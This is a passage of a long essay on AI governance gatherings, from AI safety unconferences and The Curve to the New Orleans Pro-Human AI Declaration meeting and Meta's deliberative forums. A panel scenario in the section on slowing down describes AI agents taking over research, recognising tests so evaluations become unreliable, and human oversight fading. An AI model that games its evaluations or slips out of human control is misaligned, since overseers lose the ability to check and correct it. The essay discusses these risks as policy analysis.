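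The sessions run in parallel, and under the "Law of Two Feet" participants should walk out of any session where they can't make a difference. Convenors type up the results of their sessions, and the organisers print each report and hang it on the wall during the meeting. At one conference, 200 participants wrote 65 reports, which were ready when they left. At the end everyone returns to the circle, and anyone who wishes can say what they will do next. Owen allows about eight hours to explore a subject and two or three days to reach firm recommendations. Several of the AI events lasted a day or less, so by his estimate they were too short to reach firm recommendations.

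Several of these steps reduce the influence of rank. There are no keynotes and no head table, and nobody needs a committee's approval to host a session. If a participant insists that the whole meeting listen to him, Owen tells the leader to remind the others that they may leave. He writes that self-important people quickly get the message when everybody does.

The freedom to choose sessions can also bring back differences in status. Participants may crowd into a well-known person's session and leave a newcomer talking to three people. Insiders also know which questions are current and how to word a title that appeals to their colleagues. Owen's first principle is that whoever comes is the right people, yet he also advises organisers to invite "critical people" and make a special effort to urge them to attend.

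Unconferences that let participants set the agenda can still restrict who attends. Foo Camp, for example, which the publisher Tim O'Reilly hosts every year, admits only people he has invited. Programmers started BarCamp as an alternative that the public could attend. AI unconferences have followed both models.

### OpenAI as host

In October 2016 OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, held a free two-day unconference at its San Francisco office. The invitation, *Machine Learning Unconference* (2016), described the event as having "no official organization". But OpenAI had room for only 150 people, and it planned to "tune the acceptance list" for diversity and interest. It was trying to widen the range of specialists who attended. It offered travel grants to women, minorities and other under-represented groups, but it expected everyone to be technically fluent and pointed beginners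 to other events.

At least one outsider got a topic onto the schedule. In *Showcasing big data and machine learning work at OpenAI SOCML 2016* (2016), a researcher from LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan policy institute, describes how he won a place and proposed a session on mapping poverty with machine learning. The session attracted experts from several backgrounds.

A week after hosting its unconference, OpenAI concluded in *Report from the self-organizing conference* that "the format worked". PhD students had talked to professors, and hobbyists to full-time researchers. The report gives no figures on who led sessions or did most of the talking. Krakovna (2016), a participant, wrote in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* that she had more interesting conversations than at other conferences, but also more "auditory overload". She especially enjoyed two smaller sessions, which were easier to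 manage than the crowded popular ones and had moderators who wrote the main points on a whiteboard.

Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, also helped moderate a session on safety, which became a broad Q&A. Participants asked whether companies or governments were more trustworthy with technology that has both civilian and military uses. They reached no clear answer, since companies want profit and governments are more likely to build weapons. Ian Goodfellow, who had organised the event for OpenAI, took part, so OpenAI's staff and guests were debating in its own office whether companies like it deserved trust. But OpenAI's stated goal for the conference was to accelerate AI research, and it had not asked the participants for advice on its own conduct.

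Google hosted a successor in Toronto in 2018, where participants again nominated the topics. *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2019) compiles session notes with head counts, which allow a rough check on whether moderators from famous employers draw larger crowds. In the first hour, a Google Brain researcher moderated a session for more than 40 people. A moderator from Ryerson University, a less prominent institution in the field, drew about 40 to a discussion of medical forecasting. Five people came to a session on self-driving cars moderated by someone from the American University in Cairo. The topic may have mattered more than the moderator's employer, but these are too few sessions to tell, and head counts don't show whose opinions carried weight in the discussion.

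### The AI Safety Unconference

Several groups have used the name "AI Safety Unconference". One held editions in 2018 and 2019 alongside NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, and announced another for November 28, 2022, in New Orleans. It was to be private and free, and the organisers would admit at most 100 participants by application. They listed confirmed participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and many universities. The day consisted mainly of half-hour moderated discussions, ten-minute talks and one-to-one conversations booked through an app.

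The 2022 announcement also showed a drawback of leaving the agenda open. One researcher who was thinking of travelling to New Orleans found the plan vague and late, and wanted evidence that enough interested people would be there. An unconference can't attract busy people with a programme, as a conventional conference can, so it has to rely on its guest list, which gives organisers a reason to seek out well-known people.

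The virtual edition of May 2024 was open to many more people. The *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, by Horizon Omega, one of the event's two organisers, reports 400 registrations and 40 sessions. About 140 to 150 people joined the event's chat server, but only about 60 to 100 took part in sessions, or 15 to 25 percent of those who registered. An algorithm built the timetable from participants' preferences and availability.

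Nineteen people, at most a third of the active participants, answered the survey afterwards. About 63 percent called the event somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, 32 percent rated it even higher, and one person called it a waste of time. People who gave up early probably had less reason to reply. Horizon Omega's estimate of 30 to 100 lasting new contacts is based on the same survey.

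The organisers said their system for matching participants with one another was weak, because the registration form had asked too little about them and the organisers had not given the system enough time. They also wanted to invite more senior researchers next time. Free online registration had brought in plenty of people, but too few of those whom the others most wanted to meet.

A different team organised the Melbourne edition of November 28, 2025, and went back to selecting participants. AISUM25's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that there was space for about 50 people and that the organisers chose applications over first come, first served because they wanted the right mix of perspectives and backgrounds. They expected to charge about 50 Australian dollars, or less for those who needed it. They also expected little introductory material and warned that the content would be "all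 201+", or above beginners' level.

The timetable in AISUM25's *The AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* (2025) set aside half an hour for participants to pitch sessions and vote on them. The organisers would then schedule the sessions to best meet people's preferences within limits such as the number of rooms, which they called "constrained optimisation". For example, if the same 20 people want to attend two sessions, the organisers should schedule them at different times.

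If places on the timetable depend on votes, an unfamiliar question can be left out before anyone has discussed it. In Owen's version a convenor needs no votes, so a question that interests only four people can still get a session. The optimised timetable saves participants from negotiating over clashes, but it also returns some power over the agenda to the organisers.

### Events that admit newcomers

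Other organisers drop the selection altogether. *MAISU 2026* (2026) invited anyone who wanted to help prevent an AI catastrophe to an online "minimal" unconference in April 2026. Participants needed no expertise and could add sessions to the schedule themselves, without a vote. Hosts who had no topic in mind could consult a list of suggestions, which partly offsets the insiders' advantage. Even so, teams from AI Safety Camp, a research programme run by the same organisers, were to arrive with finished projects to present.

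A six-hour event in London on November 2, 2025, welcomed "curious newcomers" alongside builders, teachers and policy people. It was to have no keynotes, and anyone of "keynote-caliber" could host a session or give a five-minute talk like everybody else. Alessandro Pedori, who wrote the invitation as Alex, had first wanted an event purely about AI safety. He broadened it partly because he had few contacts in that field and partly because he was also interested in using AI productively. His shortage of contacts suggests a difficulty for open events generally, since removing entry requirements doesn't bring laboratory staff to the meeting, and newcomers may end up discussing the developers in their absence.

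The British design firm Nexer Digital planned an unconference for March 10, 2026, and gave more of its staff the job of keeping the discussion open to everyone. In its *AI, ethics & public engagement Unconference 10th March*, participants write a title or question on a sticky note and place it on a wall divided into times and rooms. An "agenda wrangler" may then move or group the sessions. Stewards keep time in the five rooms and help people with access needs, while others go from room to room taking notes. The organisers promised to publish the main themes and, where relevant, a list of actions with a named person responsible for each. Of these AI events, this one came closest to planning for a decision afterwards, but nobody outside the meeting had agreed to act on the list.

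### Whether weak work crowds out good work

An unconference has no committee to reject poor proposals, so many of its sessions may be poor. A reader raised this objection after the organisers of an AI safety unconference wrote up their event. The reader had heard an experienced researcher worry that low-quality safety research was adding noise to the field. A persuasive but mistaken presentation might also draw people away from more useful work, and social pressure at the meeting could add to the effect.

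One organiser replied that a high bar for content can do harm. The organiser had learned a lot from a session whose host was not an expert and had not prepared a polished talk. The host knew more than the listeners, and the group was small enough for them to ask many questions. The organisers had also encouraged participants to admit confusion, ask "dumb" questions and leave sessions that were not worth their time. The reader liked these practices but had seen school and university students stay in their seats even when encouraged to leave, because walking out felt rude and nobody had shown them how.

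The organiser's answer is convincing for a dull session, since listeners know when they are bored. It is weaker for a session that is persuasive but wrong, because listeners must notice the error before they will leave. Newcomers are the least able to notice it, so they need someone in the room who will object.

Experienced people may also benefit from attending. *TAISU 2019 Field Report* (2019) is a participant's account of a four-day technical AI safety unconference in Blackpool, England. The participant, who had thought about the subject for nearly 20 years, presented a plan for extending "debate", a proposal to make AI safer by having systems argue against each other. After working out the details there, the participant concluded that the plan should probably be dropped. At a workshop just before the unconference, two of the least experienced people had suggested building "compassionate"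 AI. When the participant followed their idea through, it led back to the case for older research on safe AI.

A doctoral student commented that attending such events seemed more likely to help others than to advance one's own research. The veteran replied that attending about one a year would be worthwhile even for full-time researchers, because it would jolt them out of fixed plans. This is one enthusiast's opinion, but it points to a way open sessions can improve research, by exposing weak ideas to criticism before researchers spend months on them. The organiser, Linda Linsefors, also cleared the schedule halfway through so that participants could pursue or drop ideas from the first two days.

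The other remedy is to select the participants. *Announcing ILIADIII Aeneid* (2026) invited applications for a five-day unconference on mathematical approaches to making AI safe, to be held in Berkeley in August 2026 with 150 to 200 people. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. Choosing people this way probably raises the standard without vetting each talk, but it excludes the laypeople whom a public deliberation would need.

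### Hazardous and confidential material

Suppose a laboratory employee, absorbed in a good discussion, describes a security weakness that her company has not yet fixed. At an unconference, the session title on the wall might be the only warning, and nobody has the job of judging it. Nexer Digital's agenda wrangler could move the session, but only to balance the programme and the use of rooms. Owen tells leaders to hand responsibility back to the group when there is trouble. Participants who leave under the Law of Two Feet will already have heard part of her account. If the convenor then types up the discussion and someone hangs it on the wall, people who chose a different session can read about the weakness too.

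Publishing notes and videos helps people who couldn't attend, but it also spreads the material further, so speakers have to decide beforehand what is safe to say, or organisers have to edit it afterwards. The Toronto notes include general ideas for getting past spam filters and content moderation, along with the names of the moderator and note-taker. Krakovna named several speakers in her public account of the San Francisco safety session. Horizon Omega published 23 recordings from 2024.

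Codes of conduct often focus on how participants treat each other. Under the London house rules, participants were expected to be kind and specific, debate ideas instead of attacking people, and avoid hype. Anyone who harassed others would be removed. The rules did not cover secrets or dangerous knowledge. Nexer Digital appointed an "inclusion & safety lead" to handle support, access and behaviour.

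AI Security Forum's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires attendees to respect one another's confidentiality, and its *Information Sharing Policy* (2024) sets a rule for each session. Some sessions are recorded for the public unless the speaker refuses, while others fall under the Chatham House Rule. A moderator announces the rule at the start of each session, and the opening slide displays it. Participants may generally use what they learn but should show discretion with sensitive details, and anyone who breaks the policy may be excluded from future events. At an unconference, each convenor could write the rule under the session's title. The organisers would still depend on listeners to recognise sensitive details.

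A blanket rule is simpler. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), everything at that curated meeting is off the record unless a participant clearly agrees otherwise or a speaker in the main room chooses to go on the record. This keeps an employee's candid remarks out of the press, but competitors at the meeting can still use what they hear in their own research.

Someone has to intervene during a conversation to contain hazardous information. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises groups that include newcomers to agree beforehand that anyone may interrupt. A participant can then ask the group to stop, or replace the dangerous detail with a well-known historical case. Changing the subject quietly is sometimes better, because an objection would draw attention to the detail. Anyone who wants advice later should ask without writing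 the detail down.

They illustrate the stakes with a made-up weapon design that accounts for 5 percent of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years. If everyone would learn of it in ten years anyway, revealing it now lengthens the period of exposure from 20 years to 30. This 50 percent increase adds 2.5 percentage points to the total, assuming that risk grows in proportion to time and that no defence appears. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that engineers can usually patch a software flaw, whereas a biological weakness is often much harder to repair.

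Such caution works against the equality that unconferences try to create. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about biosecurity in the effective altruism movement, describes junior people deferring to senior ones who don't explain their reasons for fear that the explanation would spread the hazard. Experts also disagree about what counts as hazardous, so newcomers can't easily learn by watching them. The post suggests a manual of what is safe to discuss and a hotline to a trusted adviser. At an unconference, participants could call the hotline before taping a session title to the wall, even if they didn't know anybody senior.

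## The Curve and the New Orleans meeting: invited rooms with and without the developers

Unconferences that admit anyone have trouble attracting laboratory staff. The Curve, an annual invitation-only conference in Berkeley, California, puts developers in small rooms with officials, journalists and people who want their work stopped. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in New Orleans that was also invitation-only, but it invited none of the big AI companies and asked the participants to agree on a text. Some critics took part in both. The meetings had different purposes, but comparing them gives a fair idea of what developers add to a discussion and what becomes easier without them.

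### Who gets into The Curve

The organisers of The Curve planned for 150 people at the first edition, in November 2024, according to the conference's page for sponsors, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*. *The Curve 2025* (Golden Gate Institute for AI, 2025) reports that 220 came. The conference partly inspired the founding of that institute, which now runs it. About 350 people attended in October 2025. Eli Pariser, the author of *The Filter Bubble*, attended in 2025 and 2026 and published an account each time. His *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (2026) says the third edition, held from October 2 to 4, 2026, drew "a few hundred".

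The organisers call the conference invitation-only, but people can apply for an invitation or recommend a colleague. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* says that the organisers try to mix "views, expertise, and spheres of influence". Individual tickets for 2026 cost $450 to $1,200, depending on how early the person applied, and institutions paid more. The organisers offered discounts to people who could not afford the price and, in rare cases, help with travel. Journalists apply like everyone else and wear a press badge by default, so laboratory employees can see who might write about the conversation.

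The organisers also say that participants expect AI to be a transformative technology. This shared expectation probably narrows the range of opinion more than the ticket price does. The blogger Zvi reports in *The Curve Bends You* that in 2025 attendees marked on a poster how important they expected AI to be, on a scale where 10 was about the highest anyone would choose. Nearly all chose 10, and the lowest mark was a high 8. In 2026 more people chose 9 and the average fell by 0.23 points, which he regretted as backsliding, though the two years would look almost the same to an outsider. Some doubters have still taken part. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's claims, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI will spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies.

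The guests differ widely on most other questions. The speakers announced for 2026 included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; Noam Brown of OpenAI; and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind. The list also included two members of Congress and a New York assemblyman, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI named Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, in another announcement. The critics included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*. The president of a large service workers' union and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were also due to speak.

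The main disagreement has shifted from year to year. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* reports that whether to slow or accelerate AI development was already on the agenda in 2024. Zvi remembers that first edition as a meeting between people who feared AI and people who wanted more of it faster. By 2025 the contrast was between San Francisco and Washington. In 2026 the main policy question he heard was how to pace AI development if one wanted to.

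### Small rooms and unnamed speakers

The Curve meets at Lighthaven, a cluster of houses converted into a conference venue. Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that many sessions at the 2025 edition took place in spaces the size of a living room. The organisers encourage people to skip sessions and talk to one another, and provide a roster to help them find the people they most need to meet. Most talks lead into office hours, when anyone can question the speaker. This makes it easier for a parent or a union official to approach a laboratory's chief scientist, who can still choose whom to spend the evening with.

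In *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped run the conference thinks careful selection let people lower their guard, and guesses that friendships between members of opposing camps were the most important result. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) collects similar comments from participants. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she had heard dozens of concrete ideas from people at AI companies and campaign groups, and hoped to use them in training her members. The organisers asked for these comments and chose which to publish, so readers can learn little from them about participants who were disappointed.

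Critics could also put hard questions to developers in front of an audience. In the 2025 closing session, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was afraid of AI systems that scheme and improve themselves. The first questioner asked why he was building them, then. Clark answered that Anthropic had to study the dangers at the frontier and reveal them, so that politicians and the public would demand regulation. He admitted that revealing harms might expose the company to lawsuits, and lightly suggested some legal protection for companies that report on themselves. Pariser found the people from Anthropic sincere but compared the plan to founding an oil company to get oil companies regulated. He doubted that investors who had put in the necessary $100 billion would let the plan work.

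Longer sessions let opponents find out exactly where they disagreed. Kapoor spent three hours with *AI 2027*'s lead author, whose scenario has AI systems rapidly taking over their own development. Both thought that the size of coding tasks AI could do alone might quadruple within a year, and that there was a large gap between progress in the laboratory and use in the world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thought was a long way off, if it ever happened. Leicht reports in *A Coalition For The Future* that Krishnan later asked for more such conversations.

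The most consequential talk may have taken place outside the sessions. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says that many backroom conversations in 2025 were about a "grand bargain" over American law. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and people who wanted faster development would get a federal override of most state AI laws. Leicht favoured the deal and met few people who would have refused it, but he also described deep distrust, with each side wondering whether it could trick the other. The two sides were bargaining rather than deliberating, and the voters whose state laws could be overridden had no part in the conversation.

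Journalists and bloggers can report some of what happens. The organisers post videos of some sessions, leave others unrecorded, and hold some under the Chatham House Rule. For 2026 they advertised a track under that rule so that speakers could "go beyond their public positions". Zvi says the rule became the default for the whole conference because AI had become such serious business in Washington and San Francisco, but Pariser says it covered much of the event, and he names several speakers.

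### Two arguments about slowing down

One panel in October 2026 discussed how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement. It began with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of a laboratory's code, while people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, the agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end, the agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. Meanwhile, tests become unreliable because the models recognise them, and human reviewers stop saying no. Nobody makes a single decision to hand over control. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timetable, and expected recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

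The scenario also shows why a ban is hard to write. AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes proposes them, so there is no obvious line between ordinary research and the research to be banned. Many participants also feared that another country, usually China, would do the banned research first.

One panellist replied that recursive self-improvement could be regulated and was "straightforwardly a bad idea". The panellist suggested that laboratories be allowed to use a model for their own research only after it had been public for several months. If a laboratory needs four months to build a new model with the help of the previous one, a six-month wait before internal use would lengthen each round from four months to at least ten, and outsiders could examine the model in the meantime. However, the rule would reward a laboratory for releasing a model early to start the waiting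 period, even if the model was dangerous in public hands. The panellist also wanted researchers to feel ashamed of trying to go faster with less oversight. That appeal is more likely to work at The Curve than in a newspaper, because some of those researchers attend.

A separate debate was about how to regulate the overall pace of AI development. Both speakers described a narrow path between too much regulation, which could leave one government in control of a very powerful technology, and too little, which could leave a single laboratory or government in control of it. The first speaker wanted Congress to pass a law urgently. He thought research should not get ahead of society's ability to make frontier AI safe enough to spread widely.

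His opponent preferred to rely mainly on liability and insurance. Laboratories would pay for the harm they caused and would have to join a mutual insurer that pooled their risks. Each would lose money when another was careless, so it would have a reason to watch its competitors. The government would step in only for risks that nobody could insure, such as biological ones. This would avoid giving officials control over the technology, but it depends on courts and insurers reacting in time. Pariser doubted that they would, since legal risk took more than 15 years to catch up with social media. One debater also pointed out that nobody knows how to price a policy that covers "maybe we all die".

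Anyone could have followed either discussion without confidential documents, and insiders shared what they knew in conversation. A friend of Pariser's who works at a major laboratory heard a rival's plan for keeping its models under control and found it "basically the same as ours". The friend said that all the laboratories had a plan for the next 14 months but none had a reasonable one after that. The head of a laboratory said that the Hugging Face break-in had substantially increased his fear of losing control.

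A company would be unlikely to put such admissions in a press release. But readers can't weigh them properly, because they don't know who spoke. The panellist who condemned recursive self-improvement might run a campaign against the laboratories or work at one of them, and the statement would be much more surprising from an employee. Zvi adds that people with inside information on how fast AI is advancing could not share it, even at a closed conference. They could give an opinion based on what they had seen, but the critics could not check the evidence.

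### A coalition without the companies

After the 2025 conference, Clark wrote that AI safety researchers and the hard right had similar worries and might form a coalition. Less than four months later, they began forming one in New Orleans with unions, churches and progressive groups. Nobody from Anthropic or its competitors was invited.

Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, places the meeting in early January. But the organiser's agenda, on an event page for the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and the declaration's final text both date it January 26 to 28, 2026.

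About 90 people gathered in a Marriott hotel. Participants told The Verge that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders sat next to union representatives, and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president sat next to allies of Donald Trump. The secrecy may have helped attendance, since some guests would have had to explain to their own supporters why they were meeting the others. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule. Nguyen reports that the guest list stayed private, but the agenda page has biographies of people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the campaign group PauseAI US.

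Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's Futures Program, called the absence of industry "a very deliberate design choice". She said she had seen corporate interests gradually come to dominate other events on AI and society because of the companies' size, influence and money. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, contrasted the meeting with the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar. He said some of the colleagues who attended that conference were now running large companies, racing their rivals and answering to shareholders.

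The exclusion was less complete than The Verge's report suggests. The biographies include the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. The institute excluded the large companies rather than everyone who builds or sells AI. People with technical knowledge also attended, including university researchers and staff of AI safety organisations.

### How the declaration came about

The institute began work on the declaration before the New Orleans meeting. Allen told Nguyen that he had attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan, and Weingarten, who could not travel to New Orleans, helped draft the text. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the declaration during several in-person workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it before the text became final.

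Aguirre spoke first at the meeting. According to *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for an interfaith group, he argued that companies were in a "race to replace" people that was both immoral and misguided. He asked participants to identify shared principles and said the aim was to have a declaration by the end. Participants then discussed broad questions, such as whether AI would concentrate or spread wealth and power, and whether it would improve or erode human dignity. The declaration was ready when the meeting closed.

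Allen was surprised by how quickly the participants agreed. Even the least popular position won 94 percent approval. If all 90 or so participants voted, about five withheld their support. Javorsky thought the absence of both the big companies and public scrutiny partly explained the agreement. She kept hearing people say that they would not be able to argue about everything else if they got this wrong.

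The way the institute chose its guests makes this much agreement less surprising. Nguyen describes them as people from civil society who were fed up with big technology companies brushing off their concerns. They disagreed about abortion, taxes and Donald Trump, but none of those subjects was on the agenda. They also heard the host's case against the companies without hearing a company answer it. In Cambridge in 1976, by contrast, the residents' board learned which claims to doubt by listening to scientists who contradicted one another.

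The institute published the declaration on March 4, 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others would require AI systems to have an off-switch, forbid companies to exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and introduce criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America signed, as did Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

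A signature commits the signatory to little. The Future of Life Institute signed only the preamble, and the others only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute added a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. This loose wording helped attract a wide range of signatories, but a legislator can't tell from the signatures whether Bannon and the actors' union would support the same bill.

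### What the companies' absence changed

The New Orleans text is stricter than the Asilomar principles of 2017, which people from industry helped write. The Asilomar principles called only for strict controls on self-improving AI, whereas under the New Orleans text nobody should design AI systems to improve themselves autonomously. It is hard to imagine the leading laboratories agreeing to that rule, or to prison for their executives. Javorsky's argument is at least partly right, because leaving out the companies removed the people most likely to weaken the text.

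Keeping developers out of the New Orleans meeting also removed the people best placed to find fault with the declaration. The panel at The Curve struggled to say where autonomous self-improvement begins when AI already writes the code and monitors the experiments. An engineer from an AI lab could have asked in New Orleans which of those steps the principle forbids. Her employer might have used the question to delay any rule, which is what Javorsky feared. But whoever drafts a law will have to answer it, and the declaration does not help them.

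The Curve issues no joint statement. Its participants leave with contacts, a better understanding of their opponents and perhaps the beginnings of a deal, much of which outsiders cannot see. The New Orleans group, by contrast, produced a document that anyone can read, sign or attack. Weingarten saw it as the mission statement of an alliance that would put pressure on lawmakers, who might ignore a teachers' union but would be nervous about several unions, churches and conservatives acting together. The Future of Life Institute was spending up to $8 million on advertising for the same cause. The guests' deliberation thus became the first stage of a lobbying campaign, which would have been impossible with the campaign's targets in the room.

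Critics can use both formats. Allen went to The Curve in 2025, helped to approve the declaration in January and was on The Curve's list of speakers again in October. Weingarten also attended The Curve in 2025, and Julianna Arnold, a founder of the campaign group Parents RISE!, is on both the New Orleans agenda and The Curve's 2026 list of speakers. They could agree on common demands in private and then put them to the developers in person. Developers have always been able to do the same, by discussing their position inside their companies before they meet anyone else.

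### A private list

At both meetings the hosts decided whose opinion counted. People who weren't invited can't know why, and have nobody to appeal to. Leicht describes the feeling at The Curve of taking part in a "hidden conversation" about how technology, and with it the world, will unfold. He means this partly as praise, but an outsider could say the same as a complaint. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer and attended in 2025, wrote afterwards that the distance between the conference and the rest of the world "remains vast".

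The organisers of The Curve have a reasonable defence for choosing their guests. They say that no single group has all the answers and that they want people who will learn from one another. Such a meeting would be hard to fill by lottery, because its value depends on particular people attending, such as Anthropic's chief scientist. This defence works if the conference is meant only to help participants understand one another, but it becomes weaker when guests start to negotiate a federal law in private.

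The New Orleans group had a stronger claim to speak for other people, since many guests led organisations with large memberships. But a leader's view of AI can differ from her members', and the members did not choose her for this task. The institute also chose which leaders to invite, drafted the preamble and listed a dozen of its own staff on the agenda page. Excluding the companies kept them from dominating the meeting but did not limit the host's influence.

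Javorsky conceded part of this point. She said civil society groups might think they were representative, but they had to test the principles on "real people". The Future of Life Institute therefore commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, after the meeting. In its *New Poll* (2026), 80 percent preferred the institute's vision of AI and 10 percent preferred an alternative based on fast progress and light rules. The question was rather one-sided, because the first option combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, so a respondent who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it. The answers on single principles are more informative, and 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists consider it safe. Even so, respondents gave their immediate reactions, without having studied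 the subject or heard the arguments against.

Organizers who choose the participants themselves can still be accountable for their choices. James Sullivan picked the members of the Cambridge board himself in 1976, but he told the elected city council whom he had turned to and why he had rejected other methods. The hosts of a private meeting could likewise publish their criteria, the number of people from each group and the reasons for leaving anyone out. The Future of Life Institute explained why it excluded industry, but not how it chose among thousands of unions, churches and campaign groups.

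Open gatherings avoid the problem but lose much of the access. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported in October on a picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The organiser, Dony Christie, had advertised it publicly and wondered why people from the two companies couldn't meet there and work out a deal. A couple of dozen people from start-ups, large technology companies, research groups and activist organisations came during the afternoon. A researcher at a software company called safety an engineering problem, and a protester who wanted to stop advanced AI altogether disagreed. People at The Curve were having the same argument, but neither the researcher nor the protester could have committed a laboratory to anything.

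### What guests may take home

In New Orleans, the sensitive information was mostly who had come and what they had said to political opponents, which the Chatham House Rule is well suited to protect. At The Curve, some guests also know how their companies train and test models, and the rule does not protect that information.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, runs the Alignment Workshops, including the one in Seoul that was off the record by default. Under that rule, which is stricter than The Curve's, Pariser could not have repeated his friend's remark about the 14-month plan without permission, even anonymously. That would have better protected the friend from an employer who might recognise the remark, but the public would not have learned that at least one insider thought the laboratories had no reasonable plan beyond 14 months.

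Neither rule prevents competitors from using what they hear. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers the risk of participants leaking knowledge of capabilities to rivals in its guidance on international AI safety dialogues. The risk is greatest when the other side is a foreign laboratory or a government, but it exists whenever engineers from two companies attend the same small meeting.

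Safety and capabilities are hard to keep apart in such a conversation. An engineer can't explain what her laboratory's monitors look for when AI agents run experiments without describing what the agents do, how long they work alone and where they still fail. Her listener learns how to supervise such agents, but also that they are useful enough to be worth building. If she also explains how training made them more reliable, she helps a rival catch up, and her own company may respond by moving faster.

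Some subjects carry less of this risk. Laboratories can compare which incidents should stop an experiment, who has the authority to stop it and how quickly they would warn one another, without describing a training method. Hosts can put these subjects on the agenda and ask participants to clear any technical detail with their employers beforehand. This works better for a scheduled session than for a dinner conversation, but The Curve encourages its guests to skip sessions to talk with one another.

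## Public forums run by AI companies, 2022 to 2026

The hosts of The Curve and the New Orleans meeting chose participants for their position or views. Since 2022, several AI companies have also consulted members of the public. Meta has held a series of forums with Stanford University, OpenAI funded ten teams to experiment with public input, and Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to write. In November 2025, six companies jointly asked people in the United States and India about AI agents. Most participants came from outside the companies, but the companies usually chose the questions.

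### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's first Community Forum, in December 2022, dealt with bullying and harassment in the metaverse, its virtual reality platform. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries attended. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the online platform that Stanford uses for these events, give 7,863 in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Their figure is higher because they count everyone who had a place in a discussion room, whereas published reports usually count only the people who completed a survey before and after the discussions.

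Later forums were smaller and focused on AI. The counts in the table come from the platform developers. The last column shows the average time per person in the small-group rooms.

| Forum | Topic | Countries | People | Average hours in rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 7,863 | 2.4 |
| Meta, October 2023 | Generative AI | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,602 | 2.0 |
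| Meta, October 2024 | AI agents | 5 countries | 911 | 2.0 |
| Meta, November 2025 | Frontier AI; AI wearables | India, United States | 600 | 1.7 |
| Six companies, November 2025 | AI agents | India, United States | 535 | 1.7 |

These averages leave out the sessions with experts, and people who left early pull them down. Even so, the forums were brief compared with the residents' board in Cambridge, which spent about 100 hours on testimony and discussion of a single question.

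### A Deliberative Poll, step by step

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, introduced the Deliberative Poll in the 1990s to estimate what a population would think about a subject if it could consider it under good conditions. Participants do not have to agree or write a recommendation, because the organisers take the result from surveys. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the October 2023 forum on the principles that should guide chatbots in dealing with their users.

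Meta chose four countries where it has many users. The polling company YouGov then surveyed about 16,300 adults from its panels, which people join voluntarily, and 5,476 of them said they were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which would answer the surveys without joining the discussion.

The briefing material gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend, participants alternated between small groups, where they wrote questions, and plenary sessions, where experts answered them. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. Afterwards, the participants and the control group took the survey again. The process was completed by 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls.

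One German result shows how the organisers separate the forum's effect from other changes. The proposal was that chatbots meant mainly for information should give consistent, predictable answers rather than unpredictable, edgy ones. A higher number means stronger agreement.

| Average rating in Germany | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6.91 | 7.32 | +0.41 |
| Control group | 7.05 | 6.75 | −0.30 |

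Support rose by 0.41 among participants and fell by 0.30 in the control group. The difference between these changes, 0.71, is statistically significant. Chang and colleagues attribute a difference of this kind to the forum, but more than two-fifths of it comes from the fall in the control group. Their attribution assumes that participants' support would have fallen by the same amount if they had stayed at home.

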